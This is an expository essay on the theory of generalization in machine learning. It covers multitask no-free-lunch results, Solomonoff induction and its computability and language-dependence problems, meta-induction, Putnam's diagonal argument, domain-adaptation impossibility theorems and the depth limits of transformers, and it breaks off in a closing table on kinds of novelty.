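Some no-free-lunch theorems don't depend on any weighting of possible worlds. For example, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that however small the set of candidate rules, some split into training and test cases makes generalization fail for some rule. The result most directly relevant to learning from many tasks is in Hanneke and Kpotufe's *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020).

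Their learner has n examples from each of N source tasks, and perhaps a few from the target task, on which it must do well. Every task involves sorting items into two classes, and each data set is a random sample from its task. The same classifier is the best available for every task. Nothing changes over time and no adversary interferes, so the learner would seem to have N × n useful examples.

The tasks differ only in how much they reveal about the shared classifier. A source task may rarely contain the inputs that matter for the target, or its labels may be very noisy. Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with a number ρ, the transfer exponent. A classifier's excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best classifier, and

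excess error on target ≤ C × (excess error on source)^(1/ρ)

where C is a constant. Ignoring the constant, a classifier with an excess error of 0.01 on the source has at most 0.01 on the target if ρ is 1, but could have 0.32 if ρ is 4. A source with a high ρ is a poor guide, because a classifier can look nearly perfect there and still do badly on the target.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that if the labels can be noisy enough, the data sets are small and there are enough source tasks, no algorithm given only the data can guarantee a substantially better result than the target task's examples alone would allow. An algorithm that is also given a ranking of the tasks by closeness to the target can reduce its error to any desired level if there are enough tasks.

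Good data can get lost among noisy data. Suppose a learner wants to know whether a red beetle is poisonous and has five reports from each of a million villages. In ten villages, the reports are always correct. In the rest, they are correct 50.001% of the time. The correct answer is still the best one in every village, so all the tasks share a best classifier.

Pooling all five million reports gives an expected surplus of about 150 correct ones. Chance alone typically shifts the balance by more than 2,000, so the majority is right only about 53% of the time. Looking only at villages where all five reports agree doesn't help much either, even though the ten good villages are among them. Five guesses agree by chance in one village out of 16, so about 31,000 villages unanimously give the right answer and about as many give the wrong one. The sizes of these two groups typically differ by about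 250 by chance, so ten extra villages on one side are too few to notice. If the learner knew which ten villages were reliable, a single report from one of them would be enough to get the right answer.

The proof uses a similar construction. The good tasks always show the decisive input with the correct label, while the noisy tasks show it less often and with almost random labels. With enough noisy tasks, so many of their data sets look like data sets from good tasks that the learner cannot tell them apart.

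This worst case arises only under several conditions. If people in every village were right at least 60% of the time, pooling the reports would give the correct answer, and Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that pooling is nearly optimal when noise is limited in this way. Pooling also works if the good data sets make up a fixed share of the total, such as a tenth. The theorem also concerns a single target, whereas Baxter's guarantee concerns the average over tasks. A wrong answer about the beetle would hardly affect that average, because in nearly every village even the best answer is barely better than a guess.

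The original proof also required few examples per task, which left open whether larger data sets would let a learner identify the good tasks. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) proves that a gap remains for data sets of any size. In their construction, a learner without information about the tasks improves as tasks are added, but it cannot match a learner that knows which data sets are good. The number of tasks their proof needs grows extremely fast with n, the number of examples per task. At the midpoint of their noise scale, it is at least n^n, which is 3,125 tasks for five examples each and 10 billion for ten. Whether the gap remains with far fewer tasks is an open question.

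Hanneke and Kpotufe's method for using a ranking starts with the data set closest to the target and eliminates every classifier that does clearly worse on it than the best one. It then adds the second-closest data set and repeats the test on the two together, continuing until it has included them all. Finally, it returns a classifier that passed every test. In the beetle example, the ten most relevant villages supply 50 reports that all agree, which is enough to eliminate the wrong answer. The noisy villages that come later are unlikely to eliminate the right one.

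The method considers only one pool of data for each position in the ranking, whereas the number of possible selections from a million villages has about 300,000 digits. It does not require the values of ρ or the amount of noise, and the ranking can contain mistakes. For example, reordering the ten good villages would not change the pool that contains them all.

The ranking has to come from knowledge about the tasks, because in the hard cases the data cannot supply it. Hanneke and Kpotufe suggest that this knowledge may be available when a distribution drifts slowly, because the most recent data are then likely to be the most relevant. The recency heuristic for flu relies on the same assumption. A ranking is also much easier to obtain than a full prior over tasks. For example, a biologist may not know how insect lengths are distributed on a new island but still know which surveyed islands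 are closest to it.

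## Whether a preference for simple programs ends the regress

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner has to start with some bias, but the bias could be very weak. Under premise 3 of the relocation argument, each further level of learning needs its own assumption of stability. This would matter little if the top level assumed something hardly anyone would reject. The best-known candidate is that some computer program could generate the data, which doesn't require tasks or their distribution to stay the same.

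### A mixture of every program

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of predicting with all possible programs. Solomonoff induction gives each program a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. As data arrive, the method discards programs whose output conflicts with the data and predicts the next symbol from the combined weight of the programs that remain.

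According to *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024), if the shortest program for a stream of bits is N bits long, Solomonoff induction makes at most N errors, however long the stream runs. Each time the favoured prediction is wrong, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight are ruled out. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start (provided no program is the beginning of another), so after k errors at most 2^(−k) is left. The shortest program is never ruled out and keeps its weight of 2^(−N), so k cannot exceed N.

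Programs can also use random numbers, in which case the fair comparison is with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. By the log(1/w) rule for unlikely tasks, the total extra loss is at most K bits, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source. Solomonoff's own bound concerns the gap between predicted and true probabilities:

expected total of (predicted probability − true probability)² ≤ K ln 2

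For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693, even over a billion predictions.

The bound covers worlds whose rules change, as long as a program can describe the change. If insects shrink by 1% a year, the program for their lengths must include the shrinkage, which adds a few bits. A sudden switch to a new rule around the millionth observation adds the length of the new rule plus 20 to 30 bits to specify when the switch happens. If switches come at random, the mixture's total extra loss relative to a forecaster who knows how often they come is still bounded, though that forecaster can't predict when each switch will come either.

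This changes the regress because nobody has to choose the level at which to stop. A program can model insect sizes, how those sizes drift, or how the patterns of drift vary, so the mixture of programs contains every level from the start.

The remaining assumption is that the source is computable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this is still a restriction and that it's hard to judge whether nature satisfies it. A second guarantee avoids the assumption by treating the programs as rival forecasters, as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) do in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. On any sequence, even one that no computer could generate, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of a given computable forecaster by at most log(1/w), where w is that forecaster's weight. This guarantee assumes nothing about nature and requires only that the rival forecasters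 be computable, which is plausible for any method people could use.

### Why nobody can run it, and why "short" is ambiguous

Solomonoff induction is not computable, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol and no general procedure can identify them all. Sterkenburg traces the deeper problem to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. A universal method should do as well as every computable method and be computable itself. No method can satisfy both conditions, because for any computable predictor there is a computable sequence in which every symbol is the one the predictor considered less likely.

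A computer can approximate Solomonoff's predictions, and the approximations eventually converge, but nobody can tell how close they are at a given moment. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Sterkenburg notes that it is no longer universal.

The other difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. A general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages adds at most the interpreter's length to a program. An interpreter of 10,000 bits therefore allows 10,000 bits of extra loss. Theorists usually treat this constant as harmless, and it is negligible over a billion predictions, but it's enough for thousands of bad predictions at the start.

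Suppose the traveller among the berry islands uses a language in which the program "every island has the same rule" takes 10 bits and "the rule reverses after the second island" takes 30. Both programs fit the first two islands. If these are the only two considered, the odds are about a million to one that the third island will have the old rule. A language with a built-in command for the reversal could swap the two lengths, which would reverse the odds. Travellers using either language would eventually learn any computable pattern. But Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that universal priors can be distributed arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. So after any fixed number of tasks, universality alone gives no reason to expect one outcome rather than another on the next.

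Sterkenburg therefore doubts that Solomonoff's theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. The guarantee of eventual success comes from giving every computable source some weight, which many weightings do. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove a related result that, under mild conditions, a mixture remains universal when the probabilities of sampling programs change. A preference for simplicity also excludes very little on its own, since whatever a prior favours is short in some language.

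### Simplicity relative to what a learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that there is no absolute measure of simplicity. They measure a program's length on a computer that can consult all the information the learner already has, which they call the learner's information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a computer with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command, so *Hamlet* is simple from that vantage point. The choice of language also matters less. If a 10,000-bit interpreter is one of a million stored files, a program can refer to it with an address of about 20 bits instead of containing it.

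Past tasks are part of this information too. A traveller with notes on earlier islands can describe a new island as "the same as the second", so islands that resemble old ones have short descriptions. On this account, earlier tasks can shape a learner's expectations without the learner assuming that all tasks come from one distribution.

The guarantee compares the mixture with any rival predictor, on any data:

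mixture's loss − rival's loss ≤ information about the data in the rival's code + a constant

The information here is the number of bits by which the mixture's loss on the data would fall if it were also given the rival's code. The constant depends only on the reference computer. A rival whose code contains next year's sports results can beat the mixture by a wide margin when predicting them. But a billion bits of irrelevant code give a rival almost no advantage, whereas a bound based on code length would allow it an advantage of a billion bits. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create such information, even with random numbers, except by a lucky guess, and the chance of a guess worth k bits is at most about 2^(−k).

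This is a stronger answer to the language problem than treating the difference between languages as a constant. It shows that a rival can do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that the learner lacks. But Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee accurate predictions. If each new island's rule is random, the mixture will predict badly, as will any other method.

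The vantage point is also biased. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss an imaginary library of every possible book, which would be useless as a source of information because directions to any one book would be as long as its text. They make an exception for a library that someone has arranged to favour certain books, for instance by placing *Hamlet* on an altar. Real collections are arranged in this way. What is easy to find on the internet reflects what people have needed so far, and the theorem gives no reason to expect future tasks to fit the same arrangement.

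The vantage point does not make the method computable either. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any computable predictor can have unlimited regret against another one that takes about as long to run. They present the mixture as a standard for judging real systems. Sterkenburg, writing earlier in the year, is sceptical of such standards. Every computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of machine and limits, so the advice to approximate it does not exclude any method. He thinks it is more useful to ask what bias a particular method has and which data suit it. Those questions help a designer choose a method more than the ideal does, because a standard that no method can meet does not show which shortfall will matter for the next task.

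### Following the best available method

Schurz's top-level method, which he calls meta-induction, avoids the computability problem because it is compared only with methods that people can use. The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record, which Rathmanner and Hutter call "follow the leader".

This version can fail badly. Suppose one forecaster always predicts rain and another always predicts sun, and an opponent always chooses the weather the current leader did not predict. Someone following the leader is wrong every day, even though one of the two forecasters is right at least half the time. Spreading weight over all the methods and gradually shifting it towards the successful ones prevents this. If N methods start with equal weights, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds the best method's by at most log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two methods and about 10 bits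 for a thousand.

This could protect the biologist whose network was trained on species averaging 10 cm. The biologist could combine the network with a second forecaster that uses only the specimens of the current species. The combination would lose at most one bit more in total than the better of the two forecasters, whether the next island's species average 10 cm or 20 cm, and the biologist would not have to assume anything about the island.

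Schurz also claimed that this guarantee justifies ordinary induction. Wolpert rejected that claim because all methods do equally well on average over all sequences. In a 2020 article on meta-induction, however, Sterkenburg concluded that Schurz's argument comes close to its aim, but can justify only sticking with induction for now. The argument also relies on the premise that induction has been much more successful than its alternatives.

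The guarantee's value also depends on which methods are in the pool. If both of the biologist's forecasters badly underestimate how much individuals vary, both will keep losing bits on every specimen, and so will the combination. Adding a forecaster that allows for more variation would solve this, but someone has to think of adding it. Adding every computable method would bring back Putnam's problem. So the bias in meta-induction comes from the choice of methods to include.

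### Networks trained on random programs

A meta-trained network gets its prior from its training tasks, so a network trained on random programs should have a prior that resembles Solomonoff's. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested this with a programming language of seven instructions. They ran each random program for up to 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. They trained several kinds of network, in three sizes each, to predict the output symbol by symbol.

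Larger networks generally did better, and all of them beat a loose upper bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction. The networks also predicted the output of longer programs less well, as expected from the theory. In a separate experiment with a simpler source, where the exact Bayesian answer is known, the largest transformer matched it.

But the networks were far from universal. Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the transformers trained on random programs on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings, and found only a small gain in accuracy. Transformers trained on the simpler source or on the algorithmic tasks also failed when sequences grew from 256 symbols to 1,024. Ebtekar and colleagues add that random programs cannot fully explain whatever success such networks have on new inputs, because a network could fit all its training data and still give any output on other inputs. Part of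 the bias must therefore come from the network and how it learns.

Later work has moved to real data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) passed random strings through randomly initialized networks and trained a model on the partly predictable outputs. During further training on real data, the model learned faster and generalized better than it would have without this preparation.

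*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing the programs. One network trained on programs from a fixed distribution that favoured short ones, much like Solomonoff's prior. Another trained on programs written by a generator network. The generator earned a reward when a program's output would change the learner's weights in a similar direction to its recent learning. This favoured patterns that the learner had begun to learn but not mastered.

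The learner with a generator steadily improved at predicting text, images, music and speech as computing power increased, although it had trained on none of them. With enough examples in the input, it also reversed strings almost perfectly. The learner with the fixed distribution improved much more slowly and showed little in-context learning. All the models were small, with under 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues also used some text and DNA data to choose the training settings.

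The fixed distribution covers every program, but it rarely produces a useful one. In a sample of 164 million programs, Cowsik and colleagues looked for five families of number sequences and found only arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The generator had found geometric sequences by round 256 and the Fibonacci sequence by round 512. It did better because it was also biased towards learnable patterns, through a reward that Cowsik and colleagues chose after trying several others. A third network, trained on artificial grammars, had a more specialized bias, which helped only on data it suited. This network did better than the self-play learner on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

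### What an imperfect approximation loses

A network can come very close to the ideal mixture and still lack the mixture's main guarantee. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a network whose average loss over a whole sequence is at most η bits above the ideal mixture's. Averaged over the training distribution, the network's total squared error is at most 0.69η higher than the mixture's. For a single source of weight w, however, the extra error can reach roughly η/w.

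Suppose a source always begins with a string of symbols that has a one in a million chance under the mixture. After that string, the network might predict the next 1,000 symbols no better than chance. This would add at most 1,000 bits to its loss in one sequence out of a million, or 0.001 bits per sequence on average, which would be hard to notice in the training results. If the source has a 20-bit program, the ideal mixture's total squared error on it is at most 14, while the network's error on these 1,000 predictions alone is 500.

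For a program of K bits, the possible extra error grows in proportion to η × 2^K, whereas the ideal mixture's error grows only in proportion to K. The choice of language also matters more. In Li and Teng's bound, a 10-bit difference between two languages can multiply the effect of the approximation by about a million. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that choose their own actions, where a rare source and a rarely tried action can compound the error.

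Designers can reduce the problem by training more on the tasks they care about. Li and Teng show that if a family of tasks makes up a share λ of the training data, the approximation adds an average error over that family of at most about η/λ, plus a term that grows with log(1/λ). At a share of 1%, the first term is 100η, however rare the tasks were originally. But this protection depends on which tasks the designers include and how often, so premise 1 applies again to the networks that people can train in practice.

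### Where the regress stops

The regress of levels stops in theory, because Solomonoff's mixture already includes every higher level that someone could program. But it stops at a bias, which may be a programming language, a body of existing information or a pool of accessible methods. None of the guarantees can justify that bias to someone who starts with a different one.

Accepting such a bias is still a much smaller commitment than assuming that the task distribution will never change. For an ideal learner, a poor choice of language adds a fixed number of bits to its total prediction loss, after which it can follow any computable change. This counts against the conclusion that moving the assumption to the task distribution gains nothing. But a learner that has to act on the next few tasks may not have time to overcome a poor choice, and a trained network may never overcome it.

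## The kinds of novelty an in-context learner can and cannot handle

Whether a trained network overcomes a poor bias depends on what is new about the situation. Some kinds of novelty make every learner fail, some make one learner fail where another would succeed, some only slow a learner down, and some need not cause any errors. The 2009 swine flu outbreak was new in the first two ways. In its first week, a forecaster with only past flu figures could not have known about it. In the following weeks, the recency heuristic detected it, but Google's model still missed it.

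### Changes that leave no sign

Suppose a shop has opened at nine every day for a year, and last night the owner changed the opening time to ten. A customer who arrives at nine finds it closed. Studying the past year more carefully would not have helped, because the rule changed after the last example and before the next question.

Every learner can fail here, because the customer's evidence is the same whether or not the owner changed the hours. If a learner answers "open" with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p when the hours are the same and with probability p when they have changed. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A bigger network or more training doesn't change this, because the learner still sees the same evidence in both cases. The same argument applies to numerical answers. If the correct answer is 10 cm in one case and 40 cm in the other,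 the two errors add up to at least 30 cm, so at least one is 15 cm or more.

Such errors can still be rare. If the shop changes its hours on one day in 200, a customer who always expects the old hours is wrong on one day in 200, and nobody with the same evidence does better.

How quickly a learner recovers afterwards depends on what it was trained on. A learner trained only on shops with fixed hours might count how often it has found the shop open or closed, like the network that learned to predict tosses of a biased coin. After finding the shop open at nine for 365 days, it would need to find it closed for another year before it expected it to be closed. A learner trained on shops that sometimes change their hours could change its prediction within days.

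### The same examples with different answers

The same proof applies when nothing changes over time. A surveyor visits the odd-numbered houses on a street and finds that none has gas. The even-numbered houses, on the other side, may have no gas either, or the gas main may run along their side.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) use a construction of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In domain adaptation, a learner has labelled examples from one source, such as emails sorted into spam and not spam at one address, and must label items from another source, which it has seen only without labels. Here, the training examples lie at odd-numbered points and all have the label 0. The new items lie at even-numbered points and all have the label 0 in one version and 1 in the other. Any learner's error rates in the two versions add up to 1. Ben-David and colleagues conclude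 that for every learner and any sample size, some labelling gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 1/2.

This means that two assumptions that sound sufficient guarantee nothing, even together. The first is that the same rule connects items to labels in both places. This holds trivially on the street, because "odd houses have no gas and even houses do" is a single rule for the whole street. The second is that the two sets of items have similar distributions, which also holds, since any stretch of the street has about as many even houses as odd ones. It is sufficient for the distributions to be similar and for one simple rule, from a family the learner knows, to work well in both places. For example, if the surveyor knows that the gas supply stops at some point along the street, and that the point is the same on both sides, he can use the odd houses to work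 out which even houses have gas.

A meta-learned network can get this kind of knowledge from earlier streets, but it cannot check from the odd side alone whether the knowledge applies to this street.

Using the same data more cleverly can't make up for it either. A popular method gives more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new items. Ben-David and colleagues describe two problems in which the learner sees the same data. With large samples, the method reduces the error from 100% to almost zero in one, and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

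Prompts can be ambiguous in the same way. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, many functions can agree on every example in a finite context and still differ on the question. If the only example turns 2 into 4, the rule could be to double, to square or to add two, and the answer for 3 could be 6, 9 or 5. A second example that turns 5 into 10 leaves only doubling of these three rules. Labelled examples can also resolve the ambiguity in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to learners that have none from the new source. The surveyor could tell which of the two streets it is by looking inside one even-numbered house.

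### Surroundings that react to the prediction

A navigation app shows all its users that the coast road is clear, so they all take it and it jams. If the app had recommended the inland road, that one would have jammed. A better app would have the same problem, because drivers would respond to its advice too.

An opponent who picks the outcome after seeing a yes-or-no prediction can make every prediction wrong. If the opponent knows the learner's method but not its prediction, the learner can be right about half the time by tossing a coin in secret. In some settings, a prediction can also remain true after people act on it. For example, if a navigation app sent half of the drivers down each of two roads, a forecast of moderate traffic on both could come true. The learner is certain to fail only when every prediction it could make leads to an outcome that contradicts it.

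None of the failures described so far counts against meta-learning in particular. Gigerenzer's heuristics would fail in the same situations, and so would a human expert with the same information.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam argued against a universal prediction method by showing that for any computable method, there is a sequence it always predicts wrongly but another program predicts perfectly. For example, someone who always expects the train to leave from yesterday's platform will be wrong every day at a station that alternates between two, while someone who expects the other platform will always be right. He constructs such a sequence by running the method, making the next bit the opposite of its prediction, and repeating this on the longer sequence. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable and another program can predict it.

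Take the rule "predict the majority of the last three bits". The pattern 1100, repeated over and over, defeats it at every step.

| Last three bits | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule "predict the opposite of the bit two places back" gets all of these right, so the pattern is easy to learn, but not with the majority rule. This case differs from the navigation app, where a replacement would fail too.

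The majority rule is a small example of a predictor with a finite context window, whose prediction depends only on the last k bits. Every deterministic predictor of this kind is wrong at every step on some sequence that eventually repeats. Such a sequence results when each new bit is the opposite of the prediction. There are only 2^k possible windows, so one must recur within 2^k steps. The window determines both the prediction and the next bit, so the sequence then cycles, and a rule that copies the bit from one cycle earlier predicts it without error. For k = 3 the cycle can have at most eight bits, and for the majority rule it has four.

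Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg recounts the dispute in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. One of Putnam's examples was the law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws "of finite span", where each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it.

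A network with a finite window and no separate count of its position cannot follow the prime-number law indefinitely. However long the window is, some gaps between primes are longer, and near the end of such a gap the window contains the same bits whether or not the next position is prime. But restricting the world to laws of finite span would not prevent failure, because the sequence that defeats the network follows such a law, with each bit depending only on the k bits before it.

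For a large network, the cycle may be too long to matter. A window of only 1,000 bits allows cycles of up to 2^1000 bits. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a more useful measure, the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. A program for a sequence that defeats a predictor needs only the predictor's own code and a short instruction to reverse its output, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence. Legg also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself need a program of roughly n bits. Such predictors exist, if time and data are unlimited. Putnam's argument therefore does not rule out a network with billions of parameters that learns every simple pattern, because the sequence that is certain to defeat it may be as complicated as the network. Randomizing the predictor's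 choices helps little, because an opponent who always picks the symbol that the predictor is less likely to choose can keep it from doing noticeably better than chance.

Engineers can always repair a particular weakness. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) describes a simple method of using two rules and switching between them after each error. If either rule would eventually predict a sequence perfectly, so will the combination. Combining the majority rule with the rule about the bit two places back therefore handles 1100. But the combination fails on the alternation 010101. After 010, the majority rule predicts 0, but the next bit is 1. The other rule then predicts 1, but the next bit is 0, and these two errors repeat forever.

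Putnam thought that scientists escape his argument because they can propose new theories. He described a method that accepts the first proposed theory that fits all the data so far. This method will find any computable pattern that somebody eventually proposes. Sterkenburg replies that this describes a general framework, and that a specific method would also have to include a way of producing the proposals. Once that is specified, Putnam's argument applies to the complete method.

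### How common such failures are

One sequence that defeats a learner might be a curiosity, so Belot compares a method's successes with its failures. By the strictest standard, a method learns a sequence if all its predictions are correct from some point on. Each such sequence consists of a finite opening followed by whatever the method would predict. There are only as many successes as finite openings, so one could number the successes 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many failures to number this way.

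A looser standard allows infinitely many errors as long as their share of the predictions shrinks to zero. By this standard, always predicting "not prime" succeeds on Putnam's prime-number law, because primes make up about 8% of the numbers up to a million, 5% up to a billion, and a shrinking share beyond that. A method now succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but it also fails on uncountably many. To compare the successes with the failures, Belot uses a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding any finite run of bits. The first player tries to produce a sequence that the method can learn, and the second tries to prevent this.

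The second player can always win. On each turn, they add as many bits as the sequence already has, each the opposite of what the method predicts. At least half of all the predictions are then wrong after every such turn, so the share of errors never shrinks to zero. Topologists call a set "meagre" if the second player can always keep the sequence out of it, and they regard its members as extremely rare. Belot proves that the sequences on which any given method succeeds form a meagre set. A version of the result holds when both the methods and the sequences must be computable. There is also no best method, since reversing all of a method's predictions gives one that succeeds on entirely different sequences.

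Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this result does not require weighting possible worlds. It does depend on a topology, a convention about which sequences are close to each other. Here two sequences are close if they share a long opening. Belot considers this choice well motivated for sequences. He proves similar results for probability distributions, but is less sure about the corresponding choice of topology there.

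A meagre set can also be highly probable. The sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half form a meagre set, because the second player can add heads on every turn until they make up 90% of the total. Yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Belot's theorem therefore does not show how often a learner will fail in practice. Belot notes that learning becomes manageable under strong enough assumptions, for instance that the data are tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

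### Outcomes and inputs with no place in the learner

A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot correctly label a class outside that list, however many examples it sees, just as a machine that sorts coins into eight slots cannot correctly sort a ninth kind. A longer list would remove this limitation.

This differs from the insect learner that allowed only species with means between 5 and 15 cm. Because individuals vary, that learner still gave a 40 cm specimen a tiny probability, so it could go on making predictions, though bad ones. If an outcome with a probability of exactly zero occurs, Sterkenburg writes, the predictor would "go into a coma", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Kevin Kelly. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so there would be no next prediction.

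A learner may also lack an input it needs. A black-and-white camera may record ripe red tomatoes and unripe green ones as the same shade of grey. The two-line proof about the shop then applies to any learner that relies on this camera, but not to one with a colour camera. A network with a finite window likewise lacks any example that has dropped out of the window.

### Problems too deep for one pass

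A transformer computes each piece of its output in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning can depend on one another within a pass. Suppose a prompt lists every direct bus connection in a country and asks whether a passenger can get from one village to another with any number of changes. One way to answer is to find which places are within two rides of each other, then four, then eight. A route of 1,000 rides takes ten doublings and a route of a million takes twenty, so a large enough map needs more doublings than a fixed number of layers can perform.

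*Let Me Think!* (2025) gives evidence that no other method avoids this. Transformers that answer directly can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can, and these circuits have a fixed number of layers however long the input is. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, they cannot solve the bus problem for maps of every size. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve it if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which is consistent with the doubling method. Widening the layers instead would probably make them impractically wide.

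*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines this limit as a property of the task. A task's ceiling is the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach on it, and no transformer that answers directly can exceed it, however it was trained. Combining answers from a fixed number of runs, such as by a vote over ten, does not raise the ceiling.

Step-by-step reasoning, also known as chain of thought, does. The model writes down intermediate results and reads them in later passes, as a passenger might keep a list of the villages they can reach and extend it one connection at a time. The number of steps matters:

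- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model stays within TC⁰, according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds a real gain on problems that have to be solved in sequence.
- With T steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T logic gates, as the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports.
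- With no limit on the steps, it can carry out any computation that a computer can, according to another survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These results concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training will find that setting. The paper that proves the ceiling theorems also reports experiments on small transformers and open-weight reasoning models, and the results agree with the theorems.

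More reasoning cannot supply missing information, so it would not have helped the customer learn the new opening hours or the surveyor learn about the even-numbered houses. Putnam's argument also still applies, because a network that reasons before it answers is a computable predictor, and the opponent only has to run it for longer.

### Tasks that training made unlikely

A doctor sees a patient whose symptoms come from a disease that causes them in one case out of 100,000. Suppose each test result is ten times as likely with this disease as without it. After three tests the odds are still 100 to 1 against the disease, after five they are even, and after seven they are 100 to 1 in favour. The doctor will therefore get the diagnosis right after seven results but not after three.

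When a task had a small weight w in its prior, an ideal in-context learner's total extra loss is at most log(1/w). *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves a related result: for simplified transformers trained on a mixture of task families, the number of examples needed to identify the right family grows only with the logarithm of the number of families. If each example halves the number of candidates, 1,000 families take about 10 examples and a million take about 20.

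This holds only if the families differ by a fixed amount. Suppose a learner's prior favors fair coins and gives a weight of one in a million to the kind of coin it is observing. If that coin lands heads 90% of the time, the odds become even after about 38 tosses. If it lands heads 51% of the time, that takes about 70,000 tosses, which may be far more than fit in the context.

Unfamiliar instructions can also cause a delay. Tong and Zeng (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, study prompts that combine a kind of instruction that never occurred in training with examples of a task that did. They assume that the instruction shifts the model's preferences among the tasks it knows by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of examples. The evidence from the examples keeps growing, so it eventually outweighs the instruction. For example, if the instruction favours a wrong task by 1,000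 to 1 and each example favours the right one by 4 to 1, the two tasks are about level after five examples. After ten, the right task is ahead by about 1,000 to 1.

Error can also rise when some inputs become more common than they were in training, even if the labelling rule stays the same. Ben-David (2012) gives a simple bound for this case in the slides for *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*. If every input was at least a tenth as common in training as in use, the error in use is at most ten times the training error, so a training error of 1% can become at most 10%.

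The bound is useful only if the learner can reach a low error in training, and sometimes it can't. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that knows a very simple family of rules. One of the rules fits the new items perfectly, though perhaps none fits the training data. Every input is at least half as common in training as among the new items. Even so, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. To guarantee 90% accuracy with 90% confidence, any algorithm needs at least about 775 examples for a million possible inputs, and about 775,000 for a trillion.

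### New combinations and shared structure

A cook who can caramelize onions and bake bread can follow a recipe for onion bread without having made it before. With 20 basic operations there are 3.2 million sequences of five, but a learner that can carry out one operation after another doesn't need to see them all in training.

Tong and Zeng apply their analysis to such cases. A model that tries to identify the whole task at once may fail because the combination had no weight in training. If it works step by step, it only has to recognize one familiar subtask at a time. The errors add up, so ten steps with an error of at most 1% each give a total error of at most 10%. Each intermediate result also has to be an input the next subtask can handle, and either the prompt or a habit the model acquired in training has to divide the task into steps.

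Tasks can also be new in their numbers but not in their form. Suppose a learner has found that taxi fares consist of a fixed charge plus a price per kilometre. In an expensive city, a 5 km ride costs 16 euros and a 10 km ride costs 26. The learner can work out that the fixed charge is 6 euros and the price is 2 euros per kilometre, and so predict that 20 km will cost 46 euros, even if every fare in training was far lower. It needs only two rides to adapt because the form of the rule has stayed the same.

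But two rides are not enough to test whether fares follow a straight line, because a straight line fits any two points. If the city discounts long journeys, the learner will detect this only when a third ride costs less than it predicted.

The network could still fail, because memorizing the usual range of fares could work just as well in training as finding the formula. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examines which of these happens for linear tasks by training transformers on one part of the range of possible tasks and testing them on the rest. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* divides the error, in theory, into the uncertainty that even an ideal learner would have about the task and the network's shortfall from that ideal. In its bounds, only the shortfall grows as the inputs move away from those in training.

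### What an observer could know beforehand

Someone deciding whether to rely on a network would like to know in advance which kind of novelty it will face. They would have to find out different things for each kind.

| What is new | Who must fail | What an observer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The rule changed without any sign | Everyone, if they must be right both with and without a change | The plans of whoever controls the rule |
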